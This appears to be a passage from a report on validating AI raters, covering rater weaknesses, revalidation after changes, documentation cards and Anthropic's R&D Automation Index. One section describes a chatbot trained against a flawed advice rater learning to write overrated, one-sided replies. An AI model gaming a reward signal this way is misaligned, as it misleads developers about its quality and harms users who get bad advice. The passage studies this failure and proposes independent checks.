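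The advice rater would have the same weakness if its scores mostly reflected how serious the user's problem was (Section 11). To validate it for selection, developers need to compare replies to the same message.

### Training against the rater

Selection only involves choosing among existing replies, but training changes which replies the chatbot writes. Suppose one reply in 1,000 tells the user that everything is the partner's fault, and the advice rater overrates these replies by 7 points. In an evaluation, they raise the average score by 0.007 points. In training, they receive some of the highest rewards, so the chatbot learns to write more of them. If they come to make up half of its replies, the average will be 3.5 points too high.

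An error rate measured before training describes replies that the chatbot may no longer write after training. The ratings may also become less informative, as they seemed to for the shopping chatbot in Section 5. Developers who train on the advice rater's scores should keep sampling new replies and checking them in a way that doesn't feed into the reward, such as counsellors' reviews or checks for factual errors. If the reward keeps rising while results on the independent check get worse, they should stop training. Using a second AI rater as the check costs less, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

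### What a validation result belongs to

A validation result applies to a complete instrument, and the model is only one part of it. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI rater as the combination of the exact model version, prompt template, rubric, text-generation settings, the program that reads the output and the software that runs the model. Changing any of these creates a new rater. Wang and colleagues at Meta also include the scale and the threshold.

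An experiment by Usami and colleagues shows how much the judging prompt alone can change a model's judgments. Two models compared a better and a worse answer to each of 102 prompts, and also compared two identical copies of the better answer. The paper's title calls any preference between identical copies "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in darkness. Neither model ever showed such a preference. But a stricter judging prompt reduced how often they chose the better answer, from 82% to 59% of cases for one model and from 87% to 79% for the other, with ties counted as failures. A team that tested only with identical copies would have missed this difference.

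After a change, developers don't have to repeat everything. The table gives a reasonable minimum.

| What changed | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Model version | Severity, using the same anchor replies as before, and decisions near the pass mark |
| Prompt or rubric | The same, and whether the scores still measure the intended quality |
| Scale | The pass mark and the number of ties |
| Threshold only | Precision and recall at the new threshold |
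| Software that runs the model or reads its output | The share of unusable outputs, and a sample of old scores |
| Chatbot, users or topics | Error rates on the new replies, even if the rater is the same |

A new model version deserves the most suspicion, since changing the model can move average essay scores by more than a tenth of the scale (Section 7). Even a new threshold needs its own evidence. In a second study at Meta, Wang and colleagues counted posts that the same rater scored at 0.8 or more out of 1. They called these posts "judge-qualified" instead of relevant because their human audit had tested only a stricter threshold.

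### Cards and datasheets for AI raters

Readers need to know which rater produced a result to tell whether it still applies. Meta keeps its rater's prompt, model version and settings secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a later claim about Dear Algo relies on the same rater that people audited.

Machine-learning researchers publish datasheets for datasets and "model cards" for models, which record where each dataset or model came from and what it is for. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues extend the practice to AI raters, with 45 questions on five cards covering the context, the evaluation criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the rater itself. Some questions are routine, such as when a team used a model. Teams seldom answer others in public: whether anyone should be measuring the concept at all, whose values the criteria reflect, when the team stopped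 adjusting the prompt, and what harm wrong ratings could do. The last question follows the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that validation should consider the consequences of using a score.

A team could fill in every card honestly and still have a poor rater. For example, it might answer the question "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?" with a single kappa. Usami and colleagues borrow the same idea of documentation but also require each reported property to come with a test that the rater could fail and a statement of how serious each kind of error would be. They haven't tested whether such reports lead companies to make better decisions. The two proposals fit together well, since a card can identify the instrument and the claim, and the tests can provide evidence about whether the claim is true.

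### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an AI-rated figure of unusual public importance, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

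Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced that independent evaluators working inside the company would monitor the index. The scale, the caveats and the plan are useful, but none of them shows how often the ratings are right. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, doesn't give an error rate either.

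The index can tolerate many random errors because it estimates a share. It is much more sensitive to a systematic error at the boundary between "collaborates" and "leads", because most of the work is just below that boundary. Suppose 90% of tasks are at AL3 or AL4, and the rater wrongly promotes one in ten AL3 tasks. An observed 26% would then mean a true share of about 19%. The February figure is some evidence against an error this large, because a rater that promoted tasks at that rate would have found more than 1% then, unless few tasks had reached AL3. That argument works only if the same rater version, with the same prompt, rated both months.

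Many readers will also take the index as a sign of how fast AI is improving, which requires a further inference. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence on that subject in an earlier risk report. It concluded that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. It also found that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

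In November, after about 11 weeks with internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This fits a rising index, but it can't confirm the 26% because it measures a company's pace of progress rather than the share of tasks that AI leads. Outsiders also can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

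The most useful addition would be a blind check of the boundary. Staff who did the work and outside evaluators could each rate a sample of tasks, with extra tasks from AL3 and AL4, without seeing the model's ratings. Anthropic could then publish the error rate in each direction and correct the share (Section 10). It could also rate February's records again with the current rater. The evaluators could run another company's open model on the same records inside Anthropic, which would keep confidential information within the company.

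Automatic logs would provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. In a study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's labels of work sessions with such logs. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or changing code. A similar check could count how often people stepped in during tasks that the index rates as led by Claude. It would miss people's contributions outside the logs, such as an idea raised in conversation.
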